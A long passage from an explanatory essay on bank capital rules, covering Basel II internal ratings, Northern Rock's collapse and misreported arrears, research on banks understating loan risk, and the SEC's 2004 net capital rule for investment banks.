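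The committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, so that banks and supervisors in many countries could apply the rule without modelling whole portfolios. It therefore calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks. A bank that lends only to shipping companies gets the same risk weights as one that lends to every industry, if the estimates for each loan are the same. Supervisors were supposed to correct for this lack of diversification under Pillar 2.

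### What a supervisor could check

A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval before it could use IRB. One condition was the use test, which the Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains. A bank's ratings and loss estimates had to "play an essential role" in approving loans, managing risk, allocating capital within the bank and governing it. A rating system that existed only to produce a capital requirement was not acceptable.

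The use test was meant to keep the discipline that comes from pricing loans with the same estimates used to calculate capital. But it did not require identical numbers everywhere. A bank might price a ten-year loan using the chance of default over ten years, while the capital formula used the chance over one year. The bank had to document such differences, and the supervisor had to judge whether each was a sound technical choice or a way to report less risk. The test also did not protect against a bank that believed its own optimistic estimates, because such a bank would willingly use them to make loans.

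Supervisors could also compare each grade's PD with the defaults that followed, but a PD that was too low could often pass this check. Suppose again that a bank reports a PD of 0.5% when the true figure is 1%. Defaults cluster in bad years, so most years have fewer defaults than average. Under the formula's assumptions, the median annual default rate for a large group of these borrowers would be about 0.48%, so the bank's estimate would look accurate or cautious slightly more than half the time. A supervisor who relied on a run of good years could approve a PD that was half what it should be, even if no one had lied.

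IRB banks also had to run stress tests, which let a supervisor ask what would happen in a recession that the data didn't include. The most basic check was on the data themselves, because all the other checks depended on the bank having counted its bad loans correctly.

### Northern Rock's approval and the run

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank whose assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006. About 86% of those assets were home loans. DBRS, a credit rating agency, put Northern Rock's assets at close to 50 times its equity before the bank moved to Basel II. But its capital, by the strictest definition, was a respectable 7.7% of risk-weighted assets, because Basel I already gave mortgages half the weight of company loans.

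Mortgage lenders could expect a much larger reduction in required capital under IRB. For mortgages, the committee fixed R at 0.15 and left out the maturity adjustment. A mortgage with an estimated PD of 0.5% and LGD of 20% gets a risk weight of about 16%, compared with 50% under Basel I. MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading* reported that, early in 2007, the bank said it expected to be a "major beneficiary" of Basel II and would prefer to pay out the spare capital as dividends. It was also considering selling its commercial secured loans, because the new rules had changed which assets made the best use of its capital.

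The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, approved Northern Rock's rating systems on 29 June 2007. The bank published its half-year results on 25 July. A blog post, *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), quotes the bank as telling shareholders that the benefits of Basel II "enable us to increase our 2007 interim dividend by 30%." The bank also planned to raise its regular payout to half of its underlying earnings.

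Fifteen days later, banks stopped lending to each other because no one knew who was holding bad American mortgages. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* points out that Northern Rock held none. But the bank relied on wholesale funding, meaning money from other banks and investors instead of ordinary depositors. Wholesale funding had risen from 40% to 77% of its total funding, the highest share among European banks. Some of this money came from selling securities backed by its mortgages and some from short-term loans. When those markets froze, the bank could no longer replace the money that fell due.

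On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside branches the next morning. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (January 2008) called this the first British bank run since Victorian times. Customers withdrew £4.6 billion before a government guarantee of their deposits stopped the run, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

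IRB measures the chance that a bank's borrowers won't repay. A bank that funds its mortgages with ten-year bonds gets the same capital requirement as one that funds them with overnight loans. Even perfect ratings would not have helped the FSA judge whether Northern Rock could renew its borrowing in August, so the risk models are hard to blame for the run, even though the approval, the dividend and the run came within eleven weeks of each other.

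The dividend was also too small to matter much. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* put the bank's half-year profit at £346.6 million, and keeping all of it would have covered less than a tenth of what depositors withdrew. The Basel II text published by the Bank for International Settlements also set a temporary floor on capital requirements for banks that moved to their own ratings. In the first year, starting at the end of 2006, a foundation IRB bank's requirement could not fall below 95% of the Basel I calculation. If British supervisors applied the same floor to mortgage banks, Northern Rock had received very little of the relief before the run.

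Low capital requirements may still have contributed indirectly, since a bank that can hold more mortgages per pound of capital has to borrow more to fund them. However, Northern Rock did nearly all of its growing under Basel I's risk weights, and Basel II changed its plans for the future.

The Treasury Committee reached a similar view of the causes. It blamed mainly the directors and their "reckless business model which was excessively reliant on wholesale funding." It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to keep the bank from threatening the financial system.

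### What the FSA missed

The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007 and found basic failures. Moore's *The blame game* (2008) reports that supervisors had held only eight meetings with the bank in those 32 months and had given it no programme for reducing its risks. About eighteen months before the collapse, an FSA panel had lengthened the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* describes this as the lightest regime available and reports that the panel had received no financial analysis of the bank.

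A fuller version of the audit, which the FSA later published with parts blacked out, showed that Northern Rock had broken its capital rules about six months before it collapsed. Property Week reported that the bank had not told shareholders and had published a healthy-looking capital ratio of 9.74% for the end of March 2007. So the bank was short of capital in the spring, and by the end of June it had approval for a method that would reduce the capital it needed. The shortfall was a good reason to look closely at the bank's estimates, though it doesn't show that the approval was wrong.

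Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that its supervision of Northern Rock had not met an acceptable standard. In a statement quoted in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008), he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to refute. A supervisor who pressed the bank on its funding in 2005 might have slowed its growth. By June 2007, refusing to approve its internal ratings would have cost it some future dividends but left it just as dependent on the markets that froze in August.

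The FSA later found out that it had also relied on false arrears figures. Arrears are missed mortgage payments, and investors used them to judge the quality of Northern Rock's loans. The bank often said that its arrears were half the industry average, and staff in its bad-debt unit felt under pressure to keep them there. From 2005, the unit left some loans out of both the arrears and the possession figures. It removed a loan from the arrears figures once a court had granted the bank possession of the home, but didn't add it to the possession figures until the bank had taken the home.

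By January 2007, 1,917 loans were missing from Northern Rock's reported arrears. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2010) to David Baker, the deputy chief executive, including them would have raised the 2006 figure from 0.42% of the loan book to 0.68%. The industry average was 0.89%, so the bank's arrears would have been about three-quarters of the average instead of about half. Baker learned of the omission in December 2006 and confirmed it a few weeks later. He did not tell the chief executive or the risk committee, because he thought an employee would lose their job. Later in January he told market analysts that the low figures came from better collection and more careful lending.

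Staff also cleared arrears by adding missed payments to the loan, after which the bank's records showed the borrower as up to date. This was legitimate for borrowers who had started paying again. But the bank did it by hand about 6,870 times a month on average, and the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2010) to Richard Barclay, the credit director, concluded that a significant proportion of these changes broke the bank's own policies. In June 2007, the month the FSA approved the rating systems, a member of Barclay's team reported that the unit was working to targets. In July, the bank's internal auditors warned of weak controls, and the half-year results that announced the higher dividend still left out 828 of the loans awaiting possession.

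The FSA fined and banned both men, and later David Jones, the finance director. Jones accepted that he had not made sure the figures were corrected but called his penalty unfair. He argued in Accountancy Age's *Northern Rock FD banned and fined £320,000* (2010) that the bank's charge for bad loans in the first half of 2007 was only £2 million, too little to matter to its finances. That is a reasonable point about the bank's solvency at the time but a weaker one about its risk estimates, since a low count of bad loans in good years leads to a low estimate of losses in bad years.

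The FSA said it could not quantify the effect of the misreporting, and it is unclear whether the errors reached the rating systems it had approved. Suppose they did, and a bank with an LGD of 20% reported a PD of 0.42% instead of 0.68%. This example only indicates scale, because arrears and PD are different measures. The mortgage formula would give a risk weight of about 14% instead of 19%, and the bank would hold 29% less capital than it should. But 19% is still far below Basel I's 50%, so a bank that reported its arrears honestly could still have had most of the reduction that Northern Rock expected.

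The mortgages turned out worse than they had looked in 2007. Northern Rock reported in August 2008 that 1.18% of its home loans were more than three months in arrears, up from 0.45% at the end of 2007, although some of that rise may have occurred because the improper practices ended in March. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) estimated that the bank would have needed another £4.5 billion to £6 billion of capital in 2008 to carry on in its original form. By then the bank was state-owned and the housing market was falling, so the estimate can't show how far off the ratings had been in June 2007. It does suggest that the bank would have run short of capital if it had not run out of cash first.

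### Which rules applied in 2008

Northern Rock had been using IRB for less than three months when the run began, and most large banks had not started at all.

| Firms | Capital rules in 2008 |
|---|---|
| US commercial banks | Basel I for loans, plus the 1996 amendment for trading |
| European banks | Moving to Basel II, with a temporary floor for those using their own ratings |
| Investment banks in the SEC's CSE program | Basel II methods for the whole group, earlier than other US firms |

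In July 2009, the GAO still described Basel II in the United States as a plan. In Europe, banks could use the advanced version only from the start of 2008. Royal Bank of Scotland said in mid-2007 that it would be one of a small group allowed to use it, according to American Banker's *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*. The British government had to rescue the bank in October 2008. A temporary floor kept capital requirements from falling below 90% of the Basel I requirement in 2008 and 80% in 2009, much like the permanent output floor that regulators adopted later.

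These dates rule out the simplest version of the claim that Basel II caused the crisis. Lenders made the bad American mortgages, and banks packaged and bought them, mostly before 2008. Most of those banks were still under Basel I's loan rules, which had loopholes that rewarded them for moving loans into shell companies. UBS accumulated its super senior CDOs under the 1996 trading rules, which did use banks' own risk models. The crisis is therefore evidence against letting banks model their own trading risk, but it barely tested IRB.

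The failure of fixed risk weights in many of the same banks shows that Basel I was bad, but it isn't evidence for IRB. Banks had also known the main terms of Basel II since 2004 and could plan for it, as Northern Rock did when it considered selling its commercial loans. The case against Basel II is hardest to dismiss for the CSE investment banks, which had used its methods for longer when the crisis reached them.

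The Treasury Committee's later report *Banking Crisis* made the more modest charge that the Basel rules had not prevented the crisis and had arguably made it worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts." Northern Rock fits that description fairly well. In the first half of 2007, the FSA was deciding whether to trust the bank's default estimates, and the bank was looking forward to the decision. Throughout that time, anyone could have seen the bank's dependence on wholesale funding in its published accounts, without a risk model.

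## Tests of whether banks understated their risk

Investigators could count the loans that Northern Rock's staff left out of its arrears figures, but most banks that reported low risk left no such evidence. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, list four reasons why a bank's risk-weighted assets might fall once it starts using its own ratings. The bank may have moved into safer loans. Basel I may have required too much capital for loans that were safe all along. The bank's risk models may contain honest mistakes. Or the bank may have chosen its assumptions because they gave low figures, which is usually called shading.

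Researchers can rarely distinguish between these explanations using one bank's accounts, but they can with data on many banks. If two banks lend to the same company, safer borrowers can't explain a difference between their estimates of its risk. Later defaults show which estimates were too low. It is harder to tell honest error from deliberate understatement, because nobody can observe a bank's motives. Researchers have therefore looked for errors that grow when the bank has more to gain from understating risk, and for signs that the bank privately expected more risk than it reported.

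### The German credit register

Behn, Haselmann and Vig had all these kinds of data for *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021). German banks report every exposure of at least €1.5 million to a register at the Bundesbank, the central bank. Since 2008 they have also reported the risk weight, any losses and their estimate of each borrower's probability of default (PD). Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones chose IRB, and these held about half of the loans.

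These 45 banks had to switch their loans to model-based capital requirements one portfolio at a time, over about five years, and the supervisor first had to approve the risk models for each portfolio. Until then the loans kept a fixed risk weight, which was 100% for the unsecured part of a company loan. Banks also reported probabilities of default (PDs) for loans that had not yet switched, but a low PD reduced a bank's capital requirement only for loans that had.

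| Year | Waiting loans: average PD | Waiting loans: share that defaulted | IRB loans: average PD | IRB loans: share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

The banks' PDs for waiting loans were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards, as one would expect while an economy recovers. Their PDs for IRB loans were too low in all five years, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The recession can't fully explain this, because the waiting loans were exposed to it too.

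The two groups might still contain different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had an IRB loan from one bank and a waiting loan from another. German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of a company's loans, so its lenders are all estimating the same probability. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22 to 29% lower on the IRB loan than on the waiting loan.

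The median PD was 0.38%. If that understates the true PD by 22% to 29%, the true PD is between 0.49% and 0.54%, and the capital needed for a €100 million unsecured loan rises from €5.19 million to between €5.85 million and €6.09 million.

Loan losses did not justify the lower risk figures. Banks initially wrote off about 0.5% of loans both in IRB portfolios and in portfolios still waiting to move to IRB. After the banks' later corrections, losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the IRB portfolios.

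### What the banks charged

Interest rates give some idea of how risky a bank itself thought a loan was. The register doesn't include them, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from each loan's repayment pattern and the total interest the borrower paid. The average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on waiting loans. For the same company in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the IRB loan.

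A bank that really thought a company was safer than other lenders did would have had no reason to charge it more, so the authors infer that banks knew about the risk and left it out of the PDs they reported. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The same-company comparison rests on only 1,677 observations. Also, a company defaults on all its lenders together, so a higher chance of default can't explain why one of its loans costs more than another. The bank may instead be charging more because it expects to recover less, or because the borrower has nowhere else to go.

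The use test was meant to tie a bank's ratings to its lending decisions. The interest rates are better evidence that this test was not working, because banks charged higher rates on the loans with lower PDs. Supervisors could not have noticed, because they did not see the rates on individual loans.

### Where a low estimate saved the most

If banks' errors in estimating PDs were honest, their size should not depend on how much the bank gains from them. Under the Basel II formula, cutting a PD by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the capital requirement much more for a safe loan than for a risky one. Behn and colleagues therefore sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and compared the reported PDs in each group with actual defaults.

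| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 lent, using reported PDs | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that increase.

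Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Many of the loans whose risk a bank underestimated by chance will fall into the group with the lowest reported PD, so defaults there will exceed the estimates. But honest errors should also put many overestimates in the highest group, and even there defaults were 1.2 times the reported PD. Among companies that had both kinds of loan, the IRB discount was again larger for safer companies.

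The comparison between banks is less exposed to this problem. Among banks assessing the same company in the same year, a capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a reported PD about 2% lower. Banks with ratios above 16.7% had, if anything, overestimated defaults. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower PDs. Larger banks reported slightly higher PDs, though the paper made no firm prediction about size because a large bank may have easier ways to save capital.

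### Innocent explanations for the German results

Banks do not seem to have lowered their PDs as soon as a portfolio won approval. Behn and colleagues found that a bank's estimate for a given company hardly changed when the loan switched to IRB. The gap came mostly from new lending. For IRB loans made in the year after Basel II took effect, PDs understated the 2009 default rate by 0.8 percentage points more than for IRB loans made in the year before. In 2010 the difference was about one point. Loans in portfolios still awaiting approval showed no clear difference between the same two years of lending.

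The paper's explanation is that supervisors would have spotted cuts to existing PDs, whereas a loan officer can leave an unfavourable judgment about a new borrower's management out of the rating without anyone noticing. This is plausible, but it is fair to object that if the rule itself lowered PDs by a fifth or more, some of the drop should have appeared when existing borrowers came under it.

The winner's curse could also explain the pattern in new lending, even if banks estimated risk honestly. If five banks assess a company and one happens to be far too optimistic, that bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so its PD goes into the register. Consistent with this, IRB banks expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low PDs. The paper can't rule out this explanation, but a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less,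 and the IRB loans cost more.

Another possibility is that approval made the risk models rigid. Loan officers could adjust an interest rate at any time, but frequent changes to a model's PDs would attract the supervisor's attention. If so, banks should have done better under the advanced version of IRB, which let them make more of the estimates themselves. Instead, risk weights were lower and losses higher than under the foundation version, although there was too little data for a firm statistical test.

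The claims changed between drafts. A 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* concluded that the new rules had worsened banks' credit risk, and Haselmann and Vig (2015) repeated this in a summary for the Cato Institute. The draft by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) kept the estimate that probabilities of default (PDs) underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, but its claim was about how risk was measured. The 2021 manuscript reports yearly gaps between predicted and actual defaults of 0.3 to 1.5 points and says it is not alleging outright fraud. The abstract of the *Journal of Finance* version (Behn, Haselmann and Vig 2022) says that banks "systematically underreported risk" but does not claim that total risk rose.

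### American banks rating the same loans

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the PDs that different banks assigned to the same syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. Since 2009, US supervisors have required banks that are adopting Basel II to report their PDs for these loans every quarter. The paper used the estimates of fifteen very large American and foreign banks from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, it measured how far each bank's PD was from the median of the banks reporting on it. One bank was 25% below the median on average, and another was 69% above it.

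Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 points lower. The relationship also held within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by some banks always holding less capital and being less cautious about borrowers than others. It was stronger for loans that made up a larger part of a bank's portfolio and for loans to private companies, where a bank has more discretion because outsiders know less about the borrower.

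Across whole portfolios, the average probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point between low-capital and high-capital banks. Plosser and Santos estimated that this difference could improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to 33%. Slides on the same research, also called *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show a reduction in risk-weighted assets of up to 20%.

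One result conflicts with the German evidence. Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital understated risk most on risky loans, and attributed this to the shape of the capital formula, because a bank must cut a high PD by more to save a given amount of capital. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement on safe loans and attributed it to the same shape, because a small cut to a low PD saves more capital. If the theory can explain either result, neither supports it very much. Part of the conflict may come from a difference in measurement. Plosser and Santos measured understatement in percentage points, and a 20% cut is a whole point on a PD of 5% but only 0.02 points on a PD of 0.1%.

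The American comparison also lacks a check against defaults. A bank whose PDs were below the median may have been right and the others too cautious. Some of the banks were still on trial runs, so their PDs did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they already had a reason to settle on favourable methods. There is some further evidence of underreporting, because PDs from banks with little capital explained less of the interest margins those banks charged, which suggests that the PDs left out information the banks used in pricing. Only eight banks had enough loans for this test. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, still interprets the results as a sign of underreporting.

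*Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses confidential Federal Reserve data and finds that banks' estimates for the same loan also differ, especially for larger loans. Borrowers paid more when the differences came from banks' credit models, incentives or private information. But the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether banks' estimates are too low on average, so this evidence doesn't settle whether PDs have moved closer to actual defaults since the German data ended in 2012.

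### Risk weights before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche covered many more countries but had no data on individual loans. They followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. All of the banks won approval for IRB between 2007 and 2010. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell from about 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. For the average bank, that raised the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

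Basel II was partly meant to have this effect, since regulators offered slightly lower capital requirements to banks that invested in better measurement. The study therefore tested the four explanations against each other. A move into safer loans could account for some of the fall. After controlling for the types of loan each bank held, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but few banks published enough detail, so the sample shrank to 148 observations. Among weakly capitalised banks, the fall remained even with this control.

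The most worrying result concerns banks that later failed, merged under pressure or needed public money. Before that happened, risk weights fell at the weakly capitalised banks that used their own ratings, whereas they rose at the banks that had not yet adopted IRB, as they should when a bank is getting into trouble.

Risk weights also fell more in countries where the supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee, and less where external auditors had stricter duties. The paper takes this as a sign of deliberate understatement, because closer supervision would not improve an honestly mistaken model. That conclusion seems hasty, since a supervisor with fewer banks to watch also has more time to find honest mistakes.

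They also checked whether weak banks simply had bad risk models. If so, those banks should have made more loans that later went wrong, but their impaired loans did not rise after regulators approved the models. They concede, though, that a weak bank may also be slow to admit that a loan is impaired. The published article, *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2014), attributes only part of the fall in risk weights to strategic modelling, which is about as much as whole-bank data can support.

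### Identical portfolios and rare defaults

Supervisors can remove differences between borrowers by asking every bank to rate the same hypothetical portfolio. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that Britain's FSA did this and found that the banks' risk models implied widely different capital requirements. The Basel Committee ran its own comparisons in 2013 and found that, for trading portfolios, banks' modelling choices were an important reason their risk weights differed.

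The committee was less critical of the risk weights that banks used for their actual loans, and attributed much of the variation to real differences in assets. This is a fair defence, because Basel II was supposed to give banks with different borrowers different requirements. A risk weight of 30% at one bank and 50% at another therefore does not by itself prove that the first bank understated its risk.

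The hypothetical portfolios also can't show why banks disagree, because honest banks can disagree widely when defaults are rare. Behn and colleagues quote Jens Weidmann, then president of the Bundesbank, as saying in 2014 that it was "hard to assess the probability of default for low-default portfolios." The banks also know that the supervisor will compare their answers and that no capital depends on them, which may affect how they answer.

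Suppose two banks each lend to 200 very safe companies for ten years, and the true annual PD is 0.1%. Each bank should expect two defaults, but one could easily record a single default and the other four. From their own records, the first would estimate a PD of 0.05% and the second 0.2%. With the standard values for a company loan, the formula gives risk weights of about 20% and 44%. The second bank would need more than twice as much capital as the first for equally safe loans, even though neither had done anything wrong.

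Because defaults are rare, estimates scatter by chance, but chance alone would produce errors in both directions. It would not make IRB estimates too low on average in every year from 2008 to 2012, or lower at banks that were short of capital. The combined evidence that banks shaded some estimates down is therefore fairly strong, though it is much less certain how much of the €34.7 billion came from shading.

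### Inspections and penalties

The right remedy depends on why banks' risk figures are too low. If the cause is honest mistakes, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets is a sensible backstop, because it works even when every risk model is wrong. Colliard argues that this minimum can backfire if banks choose their models strategically. The safest banks have the lowest risk weights, so the minimum constrains them most and they lend less. Interest rates then rise, which makes extra lending more profitable for riskier banks and gives them more reason to report low risk.

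This result is theoretical and depends on how the loan market responds. In an earlier model by Blum, by contrast, penalties work only in combination with such a minimum. Colliard attributes the difference to Blum's simpler setting, which had just two types of bank and two possible levels of loss.

Colliard prefers penalties for improbable losses. To make them work even when the losses would bankrupt a bank, he suggests that the government could promise to rescue only troubled banks that had reported cautiously. In principle, this gives a bank a reason to be honest even about disasters, but a government in the middle of a crisis would find it very hard to refuse to rescue a large bank because its risk model had been too optimistic. Without rescues, the regulator can set capital requirements so high that every bank still has capital to lose after a disaster, or reward banks that report high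 risk, but both options are expensive.

Inspections can catch a bank understating its risk before the losses arrive, but the penalty has to be large enough to allow for the cases that inspectors miss. Plosser and Santos draw on a general result about self-reporting, that the expected punishment must exceed the cost of telling the truth. If honest estimates would cost a bank $10 million a year and inspectors catch one case of understatement in five, the penalty must exceed $50 million. Plosser and Santos noted that the rules specified no penalty for a poorly performing loan model.

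Inspectors also have to be able to recognise shading. Behn and colleagues found the German pattern by pooling hundreds of thousands of observations from 45 banks, whereas supervisors assessed one risk model at a time, often with data on few defaults. Pooling estimates across banks and collecting interest rates would help. But Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons can change what banks report. A bank that expects the supervisor to question outliers may report what it guesses other lenders will say about a borrower instead of its own view.

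## The SEC's 2004 rule and the dispute over leverage

When commercial banks asked to use their own risk models, their supervisors already had legal power over them. The SEC had no such power over the large American investment banks as whole groups, so in 2004 it offered to let them use their own risk models if they accepted its supervision. The rule did loosen some requirements, but many people later blamed it for the financial crisis because of a mostly mistaken belief that it had scrapped a limit on borrowing and let the firms' leverage soar.

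### A gap in the law

An investment bank such as Goldman Sachs or Lehman Brothers was a group of companies owned by a holding company. The SEC regulated the group's broker-dealer, which traded securities for customers and for itself, but other subsidiaries took much of the risk. Cox (2008), in *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference*, said that no federal regulator had explicit authority to supervise these holding companies.

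The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 put groups that owned commercial banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. For investment banks it created only a voluntary scheme, which a single firm, Lazard, joined. The largest investment banks were ineligible because the scheme excluded groups with a US bank, and they all owned a savings bank or some other specialised bank.

Trouble elsewhere in a group could bring down a sound broker-dealer. Regulators remembered the investment bank Drexel Burnham, which had failed because its holding company was insolvent. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, commentators began calling the broker-dealers' sister companies "black holes."

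A European Union directive of December 2002 added to the pressure by requiring financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group, either at home or in Europe. According to the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), American firms without "equivalent" supervision at home feared extra capital charges in Europe or an order to set up a separate European holding company, which would cost each firm about $8 million a year. The firms had also asked the SEC to align its capital requirements more closely with how they managed risk.

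No statute let the SEC supervise the groups, but it could set capital rules for broker-dealers. It therefore wrote the CSE program as an optional way of complying with those rules, and made supervision of the whole group a condition. Cox called this creative and admitted that it only partly filled the gap. The SEC could supervise a group only as long as the firm preferred the new capital calculation, and a firm could return to the old one with 45 days' notice.

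### Net capital and haircuts

The SEC's net capital rule, unlike the Basel accords, is meant to ensure that a broker-dealer in trouble can close in an orderly way and pay its customers and creditors without outside help. The rule therefore counts only assets the firm could quickly turn into cash.

To calculate its net capital, a broker-dealer starts with its assets minus its liabilities. It adds back some subordinated debt, which it repays only after its other debts, and subtracts assets it can't readily sell, such as buildings and unsecured loans. It then deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it owns, because the price may fall before it can sell. The haircut on a 30-year US Treasury bond was 6%, and riskier securities had larger haircuts. If a security had no ready market, the firm had to deduct its whole value.

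The broker-dealer then has to compare its net capital with a required minimum. According to the GAO, most firms that held customer accounts used a minimum of $250,000 or 2% of what their customers owed them, whichever was greater. A broker-dealer whose customers owed it $50 billion therefore needed $1 billion of net capital. Haircuts change a firm's net capital but don't affect the required minimum.

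### The bargain

A broker-dealer that joined the program could replace the fixed haircuts with its own VaR, calculated over ten days at 99% confidence and multiplied by at least three, much as banks had done for trading since the 1996 rule. Where VaR was unsuitable, the firm could use scenario analysis, deducting the largest loss it would suffer from price moves at least as bad as those of the worst ten days of the past four years. With the SEC's approval, it could also use its own estimates of how likely its derivatives counterparties were to default.

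In return, the holding company let SEC examiners inspect its books and calculated its capital every month under the Basel standards. It had to run group-wide risk controls and send the SEC the risk reports that its senior managers received. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to meet its expected payments for at least a year without unsecured borrowing. The main capital thresholds were as follows.

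| Measure | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealer's tentative net capital (before deductions for market and credit risk) | $5 billion | Below this, the firm had to tell the SEC the same day |
| Broker-dealer's tentative net capital | $1 billion | Minimum |
| Broker-dealer's net capital | $500 million | Minimum |
| Group's capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 10% | Below this, the firm had to tell the SEC |

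If a firm broke the terms, the SEC could raise its multiplier, restrict its business or return it to fixed haircuts. Groups already supervised by the Federal Reserve or an approved foreign bank supervisor had lighter terms, without SEC examinations of the holding company. The SEC expected eleven broker-dealers to apply, six of them from such groups.

### How far the deductions could fall

The SEC said openly that it expected the new method to "reduce deductions for market and credit risk substantially." It estimated that these deductions from capital would fall by about 40% on average, and by about $13 billion in total for the eleven firms.

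A broker-dealer with $1 billion of 30-year Treasury bonds deducts 6% of their value, or $60 million, under the fixed haircut. If the bonds add $12 million to the firm's ten-day VaR, the model-based deduction is three times that, or $36 million, which is 40% less. The firm gains $24 million of net capital without selling anything or raising any money.

The saving depended on the rest of the firm's portfolio. If the price of these bonds typically moves by 0.6% a day, their ten-day VaR on their own is about $44 million, and three times that is $132 million, more than double the fixed haircut. The $12 million figure is realistic only if the firm's other positions offset most of the bonds' risk. The new method therefore favoured firms with large, varied and well-hedged portfolios. It would equally favour a firm that wrongly believed its positions were hedged, as UBS did with its mortgage securities.

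The deduction could fall much further for securities that were hard to sell. Under the old rule, a broker-dealer with $100 million of securities with no ready market deducted all $100 million, so it had to pay for them entirely with its own capital. Under the new rule, if its risk model gave them a ten-day VaR of 2%, the deduction was $6 million, plus any extra charge the SEC imposed for risks the model left out. A low VaR is also least trustworthy for these securities, because the model has few real prices from which to estimate it. The SEC acknowledged that counting such securities toward capital, along with unsecured debts owed to the firm, "will reduce the liquidity standards" of the net capital rule.

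It relied on the new dollar thresholds and risk controls to compensate. The $5 billion threshold was high, and only six broker-dealers reported that much tentative net capital in September 2003. But firms measured tentative net capital before deducting anything for market or credit risk, and the threshold stayed at $5 billion however large or risky their portfolios became.

### The objections and the vote

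The SEC proposed the rule in October 2003 and received 20 comment letters. Seventeen came from securities firms, banking groups and their industry representatives, two from individuals and one from another regulator.

Most of the writers supported the plan. One questioned using risk models if that would lower broker-dealers' capital, and some doubted that the SEC had legal authority to adopt the rule.

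Most of the detailed requests were for easier terms, and the SEC granted many of them. It dropped its plans to phase in VaR over at least 18 months and to generally bar its use for securities with no ready market. It had also planned an extra charge once a firm's unsecured derivatives exposures passed 15% of its tentative net capital, but raised that threshold to 50%. It added the $5 billion early warning because these changes might make deductions smaller than first planned.

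Another commenter pointed out that a single year of data might contain no market stress. The SEC kept the one-year minimum in the final rule and told firms to consider the effects of stress when they built their models, which left much of the judgment about how to do so to the firms and their examiners.

The commissioners approved the rule unanimously on 28 April 2004. The SEC estimated the rule's measurable benefits at about $66 million a year. About $40 million came from five firms not having to set up European holding companies, and the other $26 million from putting the freed capital to more profitable use. The costs were about $10 million a year and $90 million at the start, for staff time and computer systems. The SEC did not quantify the risk that lower capital would make a firm more likely to fail.

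### The 12-to-1 limit

The popular account of the rule goes back to Lee Pickard, who ran the SEC's market regulation division in the 1970s and helped write the original net capital rule. In a 2008 American Banker article, *SEC's Old Capital Approach Was Tried — and True*, he argued that the old rule had limited a broker-dealer's debt to about 12 times its net capital, and that the 2004 rule let the largest firms avoid both this limit and the haircuts. Under the old standards, he wrote, Bear Stearns and its rivals could not have borrowed so much without "substantially increasing their capital base."

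Other writers, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder, repeated this account. They compared the supposed limit of 12 to 1 with the investment banks' leverage of 30 to 1 or more, which made it look as if the SEC had allowed borrowing to more than double.

Erik Sirri, who later held Pickard's old post, replied in April 2009 that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004" (quoted in Kwak's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*). The 12-to-1 test helped determine how much net capital a firm needed, while the 2004 rule mainly changed how firms calculated the net capital they had.

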